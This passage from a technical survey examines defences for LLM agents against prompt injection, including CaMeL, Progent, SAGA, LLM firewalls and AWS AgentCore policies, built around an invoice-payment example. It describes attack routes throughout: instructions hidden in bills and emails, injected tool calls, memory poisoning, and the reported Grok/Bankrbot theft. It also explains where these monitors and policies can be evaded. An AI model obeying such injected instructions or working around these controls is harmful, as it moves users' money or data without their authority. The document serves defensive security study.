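amount = ask_quarantined("What amount is due?", invoice, Euros)
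transfer(payee="S", amount=amount)
```

If the amount in the email is 8,400 euros, the program will try to pay it. The user requested this call, so control-flow integrity is intact. A policy can use the label on `amount`, which shows that the figure came from S's email. Because refusing every amount that did not come from the user would block ordinary invoices, a policy might accept such amounts up to a ceiling and, above it, hold the call until the user approves the exact payee and amount. The SDK's approval step in the previous section interrupts the user at every payment, whereas CaMeL can skip approval when every argument came from the user's request.

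The account number probably needs more care than the amount. The program names S, but the bank needs an account number, and the invoice may be the easiest place to find one. If the program takes the number from there, whoever wrote the invoice decides where the money goes.

### How AgentDojo tests a defence

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures both whether an agent completes its tasks and whether it resists injections. Its four task suites cover banking, Slack messaging, travel bookings, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each suite includes simulated tools and data, user tasks, and injection tasks, which are goals that an attacker wants the agent to carry out. The benchmark plants the attacker's text in data that the agent will retrieve. In one banking attack, a bill contains a hidden instruction to also pay the attacker a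 fixed sum.

After each run, the benchmark's code checks whether the agent completed the user's task, which gives the utility score, and whether the attacker's goal was met, which gives the attack success rate. Researchers report utility both with and without attacks. The checks don't depend on the agent's internal design, so researchers can use them to test very different agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), for instance, connected an interpreter for its own programming language to AgentDojo without changing the tasks, attacks or checks.

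An attack success rate may be low because the monitor blocked the attacks or because the model ignored them. To rule out the second cause, *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the run, just after the agent's first legitimate call, which simulates a model that an attacker fully controls. This method works for 609 of the study's 949 pairs of user task and injection task, because it needs an injection task whose reference solution contains an attack tool call.

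The benchmark's attacks are also fixed in advance, while a real attacker can adapt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* cites experiments in which adaptive attacks got past twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

### What CaMeL completes and where it fails

Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. They reported 67 per cent in an earlier version. The median task used a little under three times as many tokens as it did with ordinary tool calling, because the planner has to write code and sometimes repair it.

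The loss of seven percentage points seems modest for a defence that makes a class of attacks impossible. The planner writes the program before the injected text is read, so an injection cannot add a call to it, however persuasive the text is. The paper calls this provable security, although *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* observes that the claim rests on an argument from the design, not a formal proof. The guarantee is also narrower than "provable security" suggests, because the arguments of permitted calls are only as safe as the policies written for them.

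CaMeL cannot do some tasks at all, which the average doesn't show. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The planner never sees the email, so it cannot write a program for those actions. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes this as a structural problem, and better prompts won't remove it. If the planner could read the to-do list, anyone able to write to that list could choose the agent's actions.

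This limitation comes from the user's request to follow instructions in a document, rather than from a flaw that a later version might fix. Whether following those instructions is safe depends on who wrote the document and what the user meant to delegate, and neither can be determined from the request. A developer could let the user approve a second program once the agent has found the list. That would make the task possible again, but it would interrupt the user, who would then have to check for injected instructions.

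Other failures occur because each model has limited information. The planner writes code without access to the tool results, so vague tool documentation can easily lead to a broken program. The quarantined model receives the text and one question but not the wider task, so it may lack the context to pick which of several dates or names the program needs. It cannot send the planner a free-form question to clarify, because that would carry untrusted text back to the planner. *SPA* (2026), a later design that also plans first, instructs its quarantined model to return a failure value from the schema when the supplied inputs are insufficient. A program can act on that value without anyone reading free-form text from the model.

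Costa and colleagues' FIDES, another separated design, calls the planner again after each action but hides the tool results from it. The planner can then adapt as the task progresses, but the text of an email still can't determine its next step.

### Progent: rules on tool names and arguments

CaMeL requires a developer to rebuild the agent around an interpreter. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and puts a check between it and its tools. The model still reads everything and chooses each call, but a call takes effect only if the current policy allows it.

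A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool and may set conditions on its arguments, such as an exact value, a range or a text pattern. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool first and then the allow rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. By default, the agent gets an error message with a reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else.

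A person can write the rules by hand, or a language model can generate them from the user's request and the list of tools. In run 1, a generated policy might allow reading email and allow `transfer` when the payee is S and the amount is 840. In run 2, it would allow only reading email. The initial policy thus limits tool calls according to the user's request, much as CaMeL's program does.

Unlike in CaMeL, a policy in Progent can change during the task. After a tool call, a model decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether the policy may need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. Progent then compares the two policies with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If the new policy allows only calls that the old one also allowed, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, Progent treats the change as an expansion,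 which needs approval.

This lets Progent handle the to-do list that CaMeL can't. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, the policy model proposes adding the tools the list requires, and the approver accepts or refuses. But an injected instruction arrives the same way, and in run 2 it could lead the policy model to propose adding `transfer`. The solver will correctly report an expansion in both cases, but it can't determine which one the user would want.

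### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model, as both the agent and the policy model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent.

In these main tests, Shi and colleagues had the approver accept every expansion to simulate a careless user. This makes the result more impressive in one way, but it also means that the solver's check stopped nothing. The 1.0 per cent reflects how well the policy model wrote rules and ignored injections, and an adaptive attacker would target that judgement. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that hostile text in a tool result may lead the update mechanism to loosen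 the policy.

With only the initial policy and no updates, 2.5 per cent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Most of the protection therefore came from rules that a model wrote before it had read anything untrusted, which supports CaMeL's central idea. Refusing all expansions was the most secure automatic setting. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make, but these would include any expansion that an attacker provoked.

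On ASB, most failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, but whoever wrote them knew which tools to trust.

Attacks succeed less often against newer models, even without a defence. AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 in 6.8 per cent of cases without a defence and 0.5 per cent with Progent. That reduction is still worth having for an agent that handles money, but the drop from 39.9 per cent overstates what a developer would gain today.

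### Who must be trusted

Progent assumes an honest user and a clear request. If the request is vague, the generated policy may be too broad. The policy model must turn the request into the right rules, and the approver must recognise a bad expansion of the policy. With automatic approval, run 2 can end in a payment if the email misleads both the agent and the policy model.

Hand-written rules shift trust to whoever writes them. In Progent, these general rules take priority over the ones generated for a task, so anything they allow stays allowed. If a company wrote a seemingly prudent rule permitting transfers to its known suppliers, the payment in run 2 would go through even though the policy generated from "summarise my inbox" contains no transfer.

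The rule language has two further gaps in the payment example. Its conditions check the values of arguments but not their sources, so a rule can limit an amount to 1,000 euros but cannot treat a figure from the user differently from one in an email. The conditions also cannot count calls, so a rule that allows a payment of 840 euros to S would allow a second identical payment unless an update removes the rule after the first. CaMeL's program for run 1 contains one transfer outside any loop, so it pays once.

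Which tools Progent can check depends on how a developer installs it. It can run as a proxy in front of external tools, which requires no change to the agent, but the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. Progent can cover those too if it is installed as a library inside the agent, but it then runs in the same process as the software it restricts, a weakness that *guardscope* found in most access-control systems for agents.

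CaMeL also needs trusted people and components: a planner that understands the request, an interpreter without serious bugs, and someone to write argument policies and answer approval questions. But no component that influences CaMeL's list of calls reads untrusted text during the task, whereas Progent's agent and policy model both do.

### Proofs about monitors and separated models

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves and refutes claims about 25 small model agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Benchmarks, by contrast, can only show that particular attacks failed. AI coding tools helped generate the proofs, which matters little for their validity because Isabelle checked them, but people still need to judge the definitions.

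The central definition, relative security, compares two agents under the same monitor. The first may obey injected instructions, while the reference agent follows the same plan but never obeys them. An agent leaks a pair of secrets if the attacker supplies the same content in two runs, one with each secret, and observes something different. The first agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every pair that the first leaks, possibly in response to different content from the attacker.

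This definition permits disclosures that belong to the task. Suppose a calendar assistant sends the user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting. If an injected instruction makes it send the same calendar, the attacker learns only what a genuine request would have revealed. An injection that makes it send a password reset code violates the definition, because no email leads the reference agent to send that code.

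The definition concerns leaks, so it does not rule out an unwanted payment that reveals nothing. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extended the comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if every sequence of actions an attacker can make it take is one the reference agent could also produce from the same trusted inputs. The table shows whether some of the small agents satisfy each definition.

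| Defence | Prevents new leaks | Prevents new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the tools that injections can call at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Revoke them only after that read | No | No |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before the read | Yes | Yes |
| Allow one message, still unsent at the read | No | No |
| User approves the next use of a tool | No | No |
| User approves one exact call | Yes, unless the attacker sees timing | Yes |
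| Allow only listed arguments | For the two attacks modelled | No |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Separated models without labels | No | Yes |
| Separated models with labels | Yes, unless refused requests are visible | Yes |

The first row has the most general proof. If the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection can call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. An attacker who can make the agent run a small program may do better, for example by overwriting a variable that the plan later sends.

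Such a monitor can be secure but useless. One that refuses every action passes the test, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't act either. Dongol found that revoking the payment tool in AgentDojo's banking attack also blocks payment of the genuine bill, the same loss as in run 1. A list of approved payees allows the genuine payment and blocks transfers to anyone else, but it does not stop a second payment to someone on the list.

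The approval rows apply to run 1. If the user approves "the next transfer", an injected call can use up the approval by paying a different payee before the planned call happens. Approving a transfer of 840 euros to S prevents this, because an injected call can then succeed only by making that same payment, which uses up the approval.

### What the proofs establish about CaMeL

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models the separated design with a plan that reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, asks the quarantined model for a reply based on both, and sends the reply to the attacker. Without labels, this plan leaks the notes because an injection in the email can make the quarantined model quote them in the reply, even though the injection cannot add a call to the plan.

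With labels in the style of CaMeL, the reply counts as private because the quarantined model was given the notes, and the monitor refuses to send it. The proof covers every possible behaviour of the quarantined model, but the monitor also refuses the honest reply, which never drew on the notes. A planner could avoid the problem by not passing the notes to the quarantined model, so how well CaMeL works here depends a good deal on how carefully the planner writes its code.

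Labels on data can miss information revealed by a program's choice of what to send. In another of the agents, the plan asks the quarantined model a question, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are constants from the program, so they are labeled public and the policy allows them to be sent. If an injection makes the answer depend on the notes, the number still reveals one bit of them. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that led to them. This should prevent the leak, but the paper leaves the proof to future work.

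For payments, the more awkward problem is that relative integrity can accept an attack. Dongol considers an agent asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, which is nearly run 1. An injection that says "also pay Mallory £1000" violates relative integrity, because the reference agent only ever pays once. But "change the payee to Mallory" is accepted, because an ordinary invoice with Mallory in the payee field would have produced the same payment. The weakness is in the plan, which takes the payee from the invoice, so it would remain even if the model never obeyed an injection. A policy on the source of the payee addresses this, whereas a monitor that only blocks injected calls would still allow the payment.

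The verdicts apply to small models of the defences, not to CaMeL's or Progent's code. They assume that every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor, and that a fresh session clears what the model has read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a reported attack on ChatGPT that broke the second assumption. A web page planted an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory, and later conversations loaded it. Treating the memory as untrusted text restores the proof.

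The leak proofs also assume that the plan is correct, and they don't cover systems with several agents. If a separate payment agent made the transfer, as in the original example, CaMeL's interpreter could check the assistant's message to that agent but not the transfer itself. CaMeL's labels would also be lost unless the message carried them in a form the payment agent could trust.

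## Checking messages between agents: SAGA and task-specific firewalls

When the assistant asks the payment agent to pay S, its request crosses the agent-to-agent boundary. A monitor there can check whether the sender may contact the receiver and whether the message's content suits the task. SAGA, a security architecture for multi-agent systems, performs the first check, and a pair of "firewalls" built for assistants that negotiate with outside services performs the second.

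### Registration and contact policies

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) relies on a central service called the Provider, which keeps registers of users and their agents. A user joins with an email address, a passphrase and a certificate for a signing key, and an outside identity service confirms that the user is a real person. Only users can register agents, so an agent cannot add copies of itself to the register.

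To register an agent, the user submits its name, network address, public keys and contact policy. The user signs the agent's details, which ties the agent to a person and a device. The Provider also signs these details, and the agent can later show this signature to prove it is registered.

The contact policy determines which other agents may start a conversation with this one. Each rule has a pattern for the names of those agents and a budget, which is the number of one-time keys that a matching agent may obtain. An example policy in the paper has four rules:

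| Contacting agent | Budget |
|---|---|
| `alice@company.com:calendar_agent` | 15 |
| `*@company.com:calendar_agent` | 10 |
| `*@company.com:*` | 25 |
| `bob@mail.com:*` | 100 |

Alice's calendar agent matches the first three patterns, and the most specific of them gives it 15 keys. An agent that matches no pattern gets no keys, the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

These policies restrict only incoming contact. The payment agent's owner can decide who may reach it, but SAGA does not stop the assistant from contacting an attacker's agent whose policy admits everyone. If the assistant follows instructions in an email to send the user's files to such an agent, SAGA allows the contact because only the attacker's policy applies.

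### Keys and tokens

Suppose the assistant wants to contact the payment agent for the first time.

1. The assistant asks the Provider for access. The Provider checks the payment agent's contact policy and the assistant's remaining budget. If both permit contact, it returns the payment agent's address and public keys with a single one-time key, and reduces the budget by one.
2. The assistant verifies the owner's signatures on this information and opens an encrypted connection, on which each agent checks the other's certificate.
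3. The assistant presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration. The payment agent verifies both.
4. The two agents derive a shared secret key.
5. The payment agent creates an access control token, encrypts it with the shared key and sends it to the assistant.
6. The assistant attaches the token to every request. Each time, the payment agent checks that it issued the token to this assistant, that the token hasn't expired and that its quota of requests hasn't run out.

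The shared key comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each party combines its own private key with the other's public key. Let b be the assistant's private access key, with public part g^b, and let k be the private part of the payment agent's one-time key, with public part g^k. The assistant computes (g^k)^b and the payment agent computes (g^b)^k. Both equal g^(bk), which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute from the public parts alone.

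The token contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests and the assistant's public access key. Because the token includes that key, another agent that steals the token cannot use it without also stealing the assistant's keys.

The Provider is therefore the decision point for contact, and the receiving agent enforces the decision by rejecting any agent without a valid token. Messages go directly from agent to agent, which keeps the Provider from becoming a bottleneck. However, the Provider can see only that the assistant wants to contact the payment agent, not what the assistant then writes.

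### Expiry and revocation

When a token expires or reaches its quota, the assistant must get another one-time key, and the Provider checks the contact policy again. A long-lived token reduces requests to the Provider but gives a compromised agent more time to act. Users can change a contact policy at any time and can block a particular agent by setting its budget to −1. They can deactivate only their own agents.

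A token is the saved result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder required a system to update such results when authority changes. SAGA's specification seems incomplete on this point. The security analysis lists removal from the contact policy among the events that end a token's use, but the protocol's check on each request covers only the token's holder, expiry and quota. Blocking the assistant at the Provider prevents it from obtaining new keys, but unless the payment agent also discards the existing token, the assistant could keep using it until it expires or its quota is used up. For an agent that moves money, limiting each token to one request and a lifetime of a few minutes would leave little opportunity for misuse.

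### What SAGA's tests cover

Syros and colleagues tested their implementation against eight adversarial agents. The protocol stopped seven of them at the expected step. One had no valid certificate, one had neither a key nor a token, one presented an expired token, one presented a token stolen from another agent, one presented another agent's registration, one was missing from the victim's contact policy, and one tried to register copies of itself. The eighth had a valid token, so the protocol let it in, but the token limited how much it could send before it had to return to the Provider.

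An agent can also give its keys and tokens to an unregistered copy of itself. SAGA does not prevent this, but the copy has the same identity as the original and can contact only the same agents.

These tests show that the implementation follows the protocol, but not that a creative attacker would fail. Formal analysis provides stronger evidence. In their conference slides for *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) report using two automated tools, Verifpal and ProVerif, to prove that registration and communication are authenticated and that communication stays secret. The proofs assume an attacker who can intercept or fabricate any message but cannot break the cryptography. The same slides list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal. An agent that follows an injected instruction keeps its identity, its keys and whatever access the contact policies give it.

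The overhead is small. For m requests with a quota of Q requests per token, the delay that SAGA adds is

(RTT + t) × ⌈m/Q⌉,

where RTT is the time for a round trip to the Provider and t is the time for the cryptographic work, about 7 milliseconds. With a quota of ten, 100 requests need ten trips. In a test with agents in Asia and Europe and the Provider in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. The shortest task, preparing an expense report from emails, took about 28 seconds without it, so the overhead was below 0.6 per cent. Almost all the time went to the language models, and even a quota of one would probably go unnoticed by someone waiting for a payment.

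SAGA assumes that the Provider follows its own protocol. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that a compromised Provider can admit users without checking their identity, discard a request to revoke an agent, or let agents communicate against the contact policy. The Provider cannot forge one-time keys, because the owner signs each one, but it can give a genuine key to the wrong agent.

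One remedy is to run copies of the Provider on several machines and require a quorum to agree on every operation. This cut throughput to roughly 1 per cent of SAGA's for the most common requests. Checking the Provider's logs for misbehaviour kept about 95 per cent of the throughput, and sending it test requests with known answers kept about 85 per cent, but both methods detect a bad Provider without preventing its decisions. Laws and colleagues also propose a mixture in which only the most privileged agents, presumably including payment agents, use the quorum.

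SAGA also doesn't cover communication through other channels, such as a file or web page that both agents can edit. Agents can bypass a contact policy unless network and file restrictions close those channels.

### Turning free text into fields

Once SAGA has admitted an agent, that agent can write anything. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) restricts the content of messages. In the paper, an assistant deals with a company's agent on the user's behalf, for example to book a trip. The company's agent may be honest, self-interested or hostile, and it can change its approach from one message to the next. Fixing every action in advance, as CaMeL does, suits this setting badly because the assistant has to respond to offers it hasn't received yet.

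The language converter firewall stands between the external agent and the assistant. For each kind of task, a specification lists the permitted fields and the values each may take. A travel specification, for example, has a star rating from 1 to 5, a numeric price per night, and a cancellation policy with three possible values. An incoming message goes through three stages.

1. A language model reads the message and the specification, and extracts values for the fields.
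2. Ordinary software checks the result. It deletes unknown fields, values outside the permitted list, and text where a number belongs.
3. The software replaces any remaining free text, such as a hotel's name, with a label such as `hotel_1`. It restores the real name when the assistant replies.

In one example, a travel agent recommends two hotels in Berlin, remarks that the user works in technology and asks for the employer's name to find a corporate discount. It also asks about the user's budget. The assistant receives the dates, prices and ratings, and a field indicating that the agent needs the budget confirmed. It never receives the question about the employer because the specification has no field for it.

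This monitor mostly returns the verdict "alter". The second-stage software is simple enough to verify in roughly Anderson's sense, but the first-stage model is not. A hostile message may well mislead the model, but the model can pass on only permitted values. It might still extract the wrong price, and the software would accept it because it checks only the form of a value. An attacker gains little from this, since the external agent could have quoted the false price openly.

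### Cutting the user's data to what the task needs

An assistant can also disclose too much without any manipulation. The data abstraction firewall therefore filters the user's stored data before the assistant receives it. A language model applies rules for the type of task, passing some items, blocking others and making the rest less precise. For a family holiday, a home address in Paris becomes "departing from Paris area" and exact ages become "adult" or "child". The firewall blocks passport numbers but lets through a strawberry allergy, because restaurants need to know about it.

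The data abstraction firewall receives only the stored data and the rules, so the external agent cannot influence it. Even if the external agent persuades the assistant to share more, the assistant cannot reveal details it never received. A filter on the assistant's outgoing messages would act after the assistant has read the external agent's messages, which could influence both the assistant's wording and a model that checks it.

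This protection is weaker than the converter's in one respect, because no ordinary software checks what the model lets through. It also assumes that the stored data is trustworthy. The threat model used by Abdelnabi and colleagues excludes documents that contain injected instructions. An inbox containing emails from strangers doesn't satisfy that assumption.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the converter's specifications and the data rules from recorded conversations. For the specifications, it used only conversations without attacks, because attacks would have led it to include fields that no legitimate task needs. For the data rules, it used conversations with and without attacks, because a model given only harmless conversations may write rules that are too permissive.

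### How well the firewalls worked

The tests used ConVerse, a benchmark with 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. The attacks are attempts to extract private information, change the user's plans or provoke an action, such as an email that the user didn't request. The same model played the assistant, the external agent and the user's simulated environment, and GPT-5 judged each result against written criteria.

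The firewalls cut the average success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 across the three domains from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent, and that of security attacks from 60.4 to 3.4 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the success rate of privacy attacks fell from 72.9 to 16.8 per cent. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested each firewall alone with GPT-5 on travel planning.

| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
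|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language converter only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The converter provided nearly all the protection against security attacks, and the small difference between the last two figures in that column is within the margin of error. Each firewall helped against privacy attacks, and combining them helped more. The converter probably protects privacy so well because an assistant that never receives a request for a detail is less likely to disclose it.

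Making data less precise also worked better than either passing or blocking it whole. Abdelnabi and colleagues adapted an earlier defence, AirGapAgent, which asks a model whether each item is relevant and then releases or withholds the whole item. With it, 67.3 per cent of privacy attacks succeeded on a subset of the travel tests, against 5.5 per cent with the two firewalls. The hardest cases involved information that the task needed only in less detail, and 23.8 per cent of those attacks still succeeded against the firewalls. In a typical failure, the assistant mentioned "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough.

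The quality ratings of the assistant's plans mostly rose slightly, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to deal with. In the privacy tests, however, the share of required elements in Gemini 2.5 Pro's travel plans fell from 90.5 to 86.7 per cent, although the margins of error overlap.

All the models date from 2025. Newer models may be better at resisting manipulation, but they may also be better at manipulating, and in these tests the same model did both. This should affect the converter less than a classifier, because the converter's format has no field for a manipulative sentence, however persuasive.

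### What a fixed format costs

The converter removes useful information along with manipulation. If a hotel's agent reports that the lift is out of order and the specification has no field for this, an assistant booking for a wheelchair user would never receive the warning. Somebody can add a field, but usually only after noticing the gap. Replacing hotel names with labels such as `hotel_1` also prevents the assistant from using background information about a particular hotel or looking up independent reviews.

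The specifications in the tests had 112 to 217 fields, which is manageable for travel or insurance. Writing software together or working through an open problem would require far more free text, and if the converter replaced that text with labels, the assistant would have very little to work with. Each firewall also adds a language model call on every turn that uses it, although a small model might be enough.

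Correctly formatted fields can still contain bad offers. About three quarters of the remaining security failures involved products or add-ons that the user did not need, mostly in insurance. The converter removed the sales talk, but the offers still got through because they were relevant and correctly typed. A fabricated price also gets through if it has the right form. The converter may make fraud harder to notice, because it removes pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious of a very low price.

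Messages about payments suit a fixed format much better than messages about holidays do. A payee, an amount, a currency and an invoice number cover most of what one agent needs to tell another. But an unauthorised payment needs exactly the same fields, so the format alone does not exclude it.

### Grok, Bankrbot and an order that nobody authorised

A theft in 2026 exploited this problem. Bankrbot is an agent that transfers cryptocurrency for accounts on the social network X. Its platform, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for each account that interacts with it, including the account of xAI's chatbot, Grok. *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a Russian-language report by The Insider based on coverage by the crypto news site CryptoSlate, describes how an attacker led Grok to publish a reply that tagged Bankrbot and contained a transfer order. Bankrbot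 treated the reply as an instruction and sent three billion DRB tokens, worth about $200,000, to an unauthorised wallet. A Bankr developer said 80 per cent of the funds had since been returned.

Authentication would not have prevented this. The reply came from Grok's own account, and according to the developer, whoever controls an account on X controls its wallet. But no one entitled to spend the money had asked for the transfer. Grok was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because a stranger used its authority by getting it to repeat some words.

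An earlier version of Bankr's agent refused to process Grok's replies, to prevent such injections. The developers didn't carry this block over to the latest version, and they banned commands from Grok's account after the theft. In SAGA, the equivalent would be a rule in Bankrbot's contact policy, which the Provider stores outside the agent. Rewriting the agent would not have removed that rule, which is a fairly strong argument for keeping policy out of agent code. But the rule would also block transfers that Grok's operators wanted. Requiring a set format for transfer orders would have helped less, because a normal order also contains an amount and a destination.

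### What has to travel with a request

To distinguish a genuine order from one that an attacker planted, the receiving agent needs information from earlier in the chain. A request should carry:

- the originating client, whose authority the request uses;
- the task that the client set;
- the scope, meaning the actions that the receiver may take for that task;
- the sources of the values in the request, such as the user or an email.

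The client's identity is not enough by itself, because both runs of the payment example have the same user but differ in task and scope.

The scope of permitted actions should never grow as agents pass work along. Let C₀ be the set of actions the client permits for a task, and let Cᵢ be the set that remains after i handovers. If every handover satisfies Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, no agent can receive permission for an action outside C₀. In run 1, C₀ contains reading the inbox and making one transfer of 840 euros to S, and the assistant passes on only the transfer. In run 2, C₀ contains only reading the inbox, so the assistant has no payment authority to pass on, whatever instructions S's email contains.

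This works only if the assistant cannot write the scope itself. A component at the client boundary could sign C₀ before the assistant reads any email, and the payment agent could check that signature and each later reduction. The signed grant also needs a unique number and an expiry time, and the payment agent must record that the grant has been used. Otherwise an assistant that still held the grant from run 1 could use it to pay S again in run 2.

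If the user doesn't specify an amount, the scope can only set a maximum, and the payment agent also needs trustworthy labels for the sources. CaMeL's interpreter could supply these labels for one agent.

SAGA's token carries much less. None of its five components specifies a task or a permitted action, although Syros and colleagues describe the token as scoped to a task. They also discuss a proposal by South and colleagues that comes closer. Users would issue delegation tokens to their agents, based on OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving applications limited access, and software would translate the users' instructions into structured permissions for review. When *SAGA* appeared, nobody had implemented and evaluated that proposal in a real system.

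### Agents that belong to different organisations

Within one company, the same team can run the client boundary, both agents and a common log. If the payment agent belongs to another company, the two companies first need a way to recognise each other's agents. SAGA provides one if both use the same Provider, but Syros and colleagues leave cooperation between several Providers to future work.

A signature can prove that the customer's company issued a grant, but not that an employee there asked for the payment. The payment company has no access to the log that would show this. A label such as "amount supplied by the user" is only as reliable as the software that attached it. The companies also have to agree on what a permission means, for example whether "pay the invoice" includes a late fee. A contract would probably have to specify who bears the loss when a correctly signed order turns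 out to be false.

Sharing more of the history would help the receiver, but it conflicts with the aim of the data abstraction firewall. The user's full request and the emails behind it may contain information the payment company doesn't need. A narrow grant for one payee and one amount reveals much less than that history. A short expiry time also helps, because a company that revokes a grant cannot be sure when the other side will act on the revocation.

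The language converter doesn't need this cooperation. A company can put it in front of its own assistant without the other side's knowledge, and it is designed for cases where the other side may be hostile. For false offers, Abdelnabi and colleagues point to existing market protections, such as booking confirmations, reputation and legal liability. SAGA contributes to these by linking each agent to a person who can be held responsible.

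### The verdict on the two runs

SAGA allows the payment in both runs. The assistant is on the payment agent's contact policy, so it can obtain a key and then a token, and it presents that token with the same request each time. If it still holds a valid token from run 1, the Provider isn't involved in run 2. Removing the assistant from the policy would prevent the unwanted payment, but also the one the user requested.

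A language converter in front of the payment agent would also allow both payments, because in each run it would turn "Pay S 840 euros" into a valid payee, amount and currency. The data abstraction firewall filters what the assistant reads from the inbox, but its rules concern privacy, and its model could follow the instruction in S's email.

The converter might work better between the inbox and the assistant. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest their approach may extend to retrieved documents and tool outputs. S's email would reach the assistant as an invoice number, an amount and a due date, with no field for an instruction to pay. In run 1 the assistant would still have what it needs to pay the invoice. In run 2 it would probably include the invoice in its summary, although it might decide on its own that an overdue bill needs paying. If it did, the payment agent would receive the same authenticated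 request as in run 1, and without a signed scope it would have no basis for refusing it.

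## Checking tool calls at a gateway: Amazon's AgentCore Policy

In the payment example, money moves only when the payment agent calls `transfer`. A monitor can check that call on the network, after it leaves the agent and before it reaches the tool. The usual component for this is a gateway, a proxy between agents and tool servers that can inspect and refuse messages. Amazon's AgentCore Policy attaches a policy engine to such a gateway. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, released it for general use in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes it as a way for security teams to set rules for tools without changing the agents' code.

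### One call from agent to tool

The agent and the gateway communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for messages between agents and tool servers. In the flow that AWS's *Policy Overview* describes, a payment would take these steps.

1. The payment agent sends the gateway a call to `transfer`, with the payee S and the amount 840. An access token accompanies the call and contains claims about the caller, such as a user ID, a username and a role.
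2. The gateway combines the token and the call into an authorization request with four parts: the principal (who is calling), the action (which tool), the resource (which gateway) and the context (the arguments).
3. The policy engine evaluates the request against every applicable rule and returns allow or deny.
4. The gateway forwards an allowed call to the tool. If the engine denies the call, the tool never receives it.

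The engine decides whether to allow each tool call, and the gateway enforces the decision. Both run outside the agent's code, so an agent that obeys an injected instruction can't change the rules unless it has permission to administer the gateway.

The principal depends on how the gateway authenticates its callers. With OAuth, the engine receives the token's subject and can test its other claims. With Amazon's own identity system, it receives only an identifier for the caller, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. Neither the subject nor the identifier has to refer to the person who set the task. The token in the overview has the username "refund-agent", but AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses nearly the same rule for a user called John. The engine only compares the names, so whoever issues the tokens determines whether a rule applies to an agent or to the person behind it.

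### An amount limit in Cedar

Developers can write the rules in Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language. Each rule either permits or forbids requests, and the engine evaluates it independently of the others. The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule and no forbid rule matches it, and denies it otherwise.

If no rule matches, the engine denies the request, so an engine with no rules denies every request. A prohibition overrides any permit, so if a security team forbids transfers above 10,000 euros, no permit that another team adds later can allow them.

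The following rule lets the payment agent transfer up to 1,000 euros, if the tool takes whole euros:

```cedar
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"BankTool___transfer",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-central-1:123456789012:gateway/payments"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "payment-agent" &&
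  context.input.amount <= 1000
};
```

| Request | Rule matches? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: payment agent, S, 840 euros | Yes | Allow |
| Run 2: payment agent, S, 840 euros | Yes | Allow |
| Payment agent, S, 84,000 euros | No | Deny |
| Assistant, S, 840 euros | No | Deny |

The rule works as written, and it allows the payment that the user never requested.

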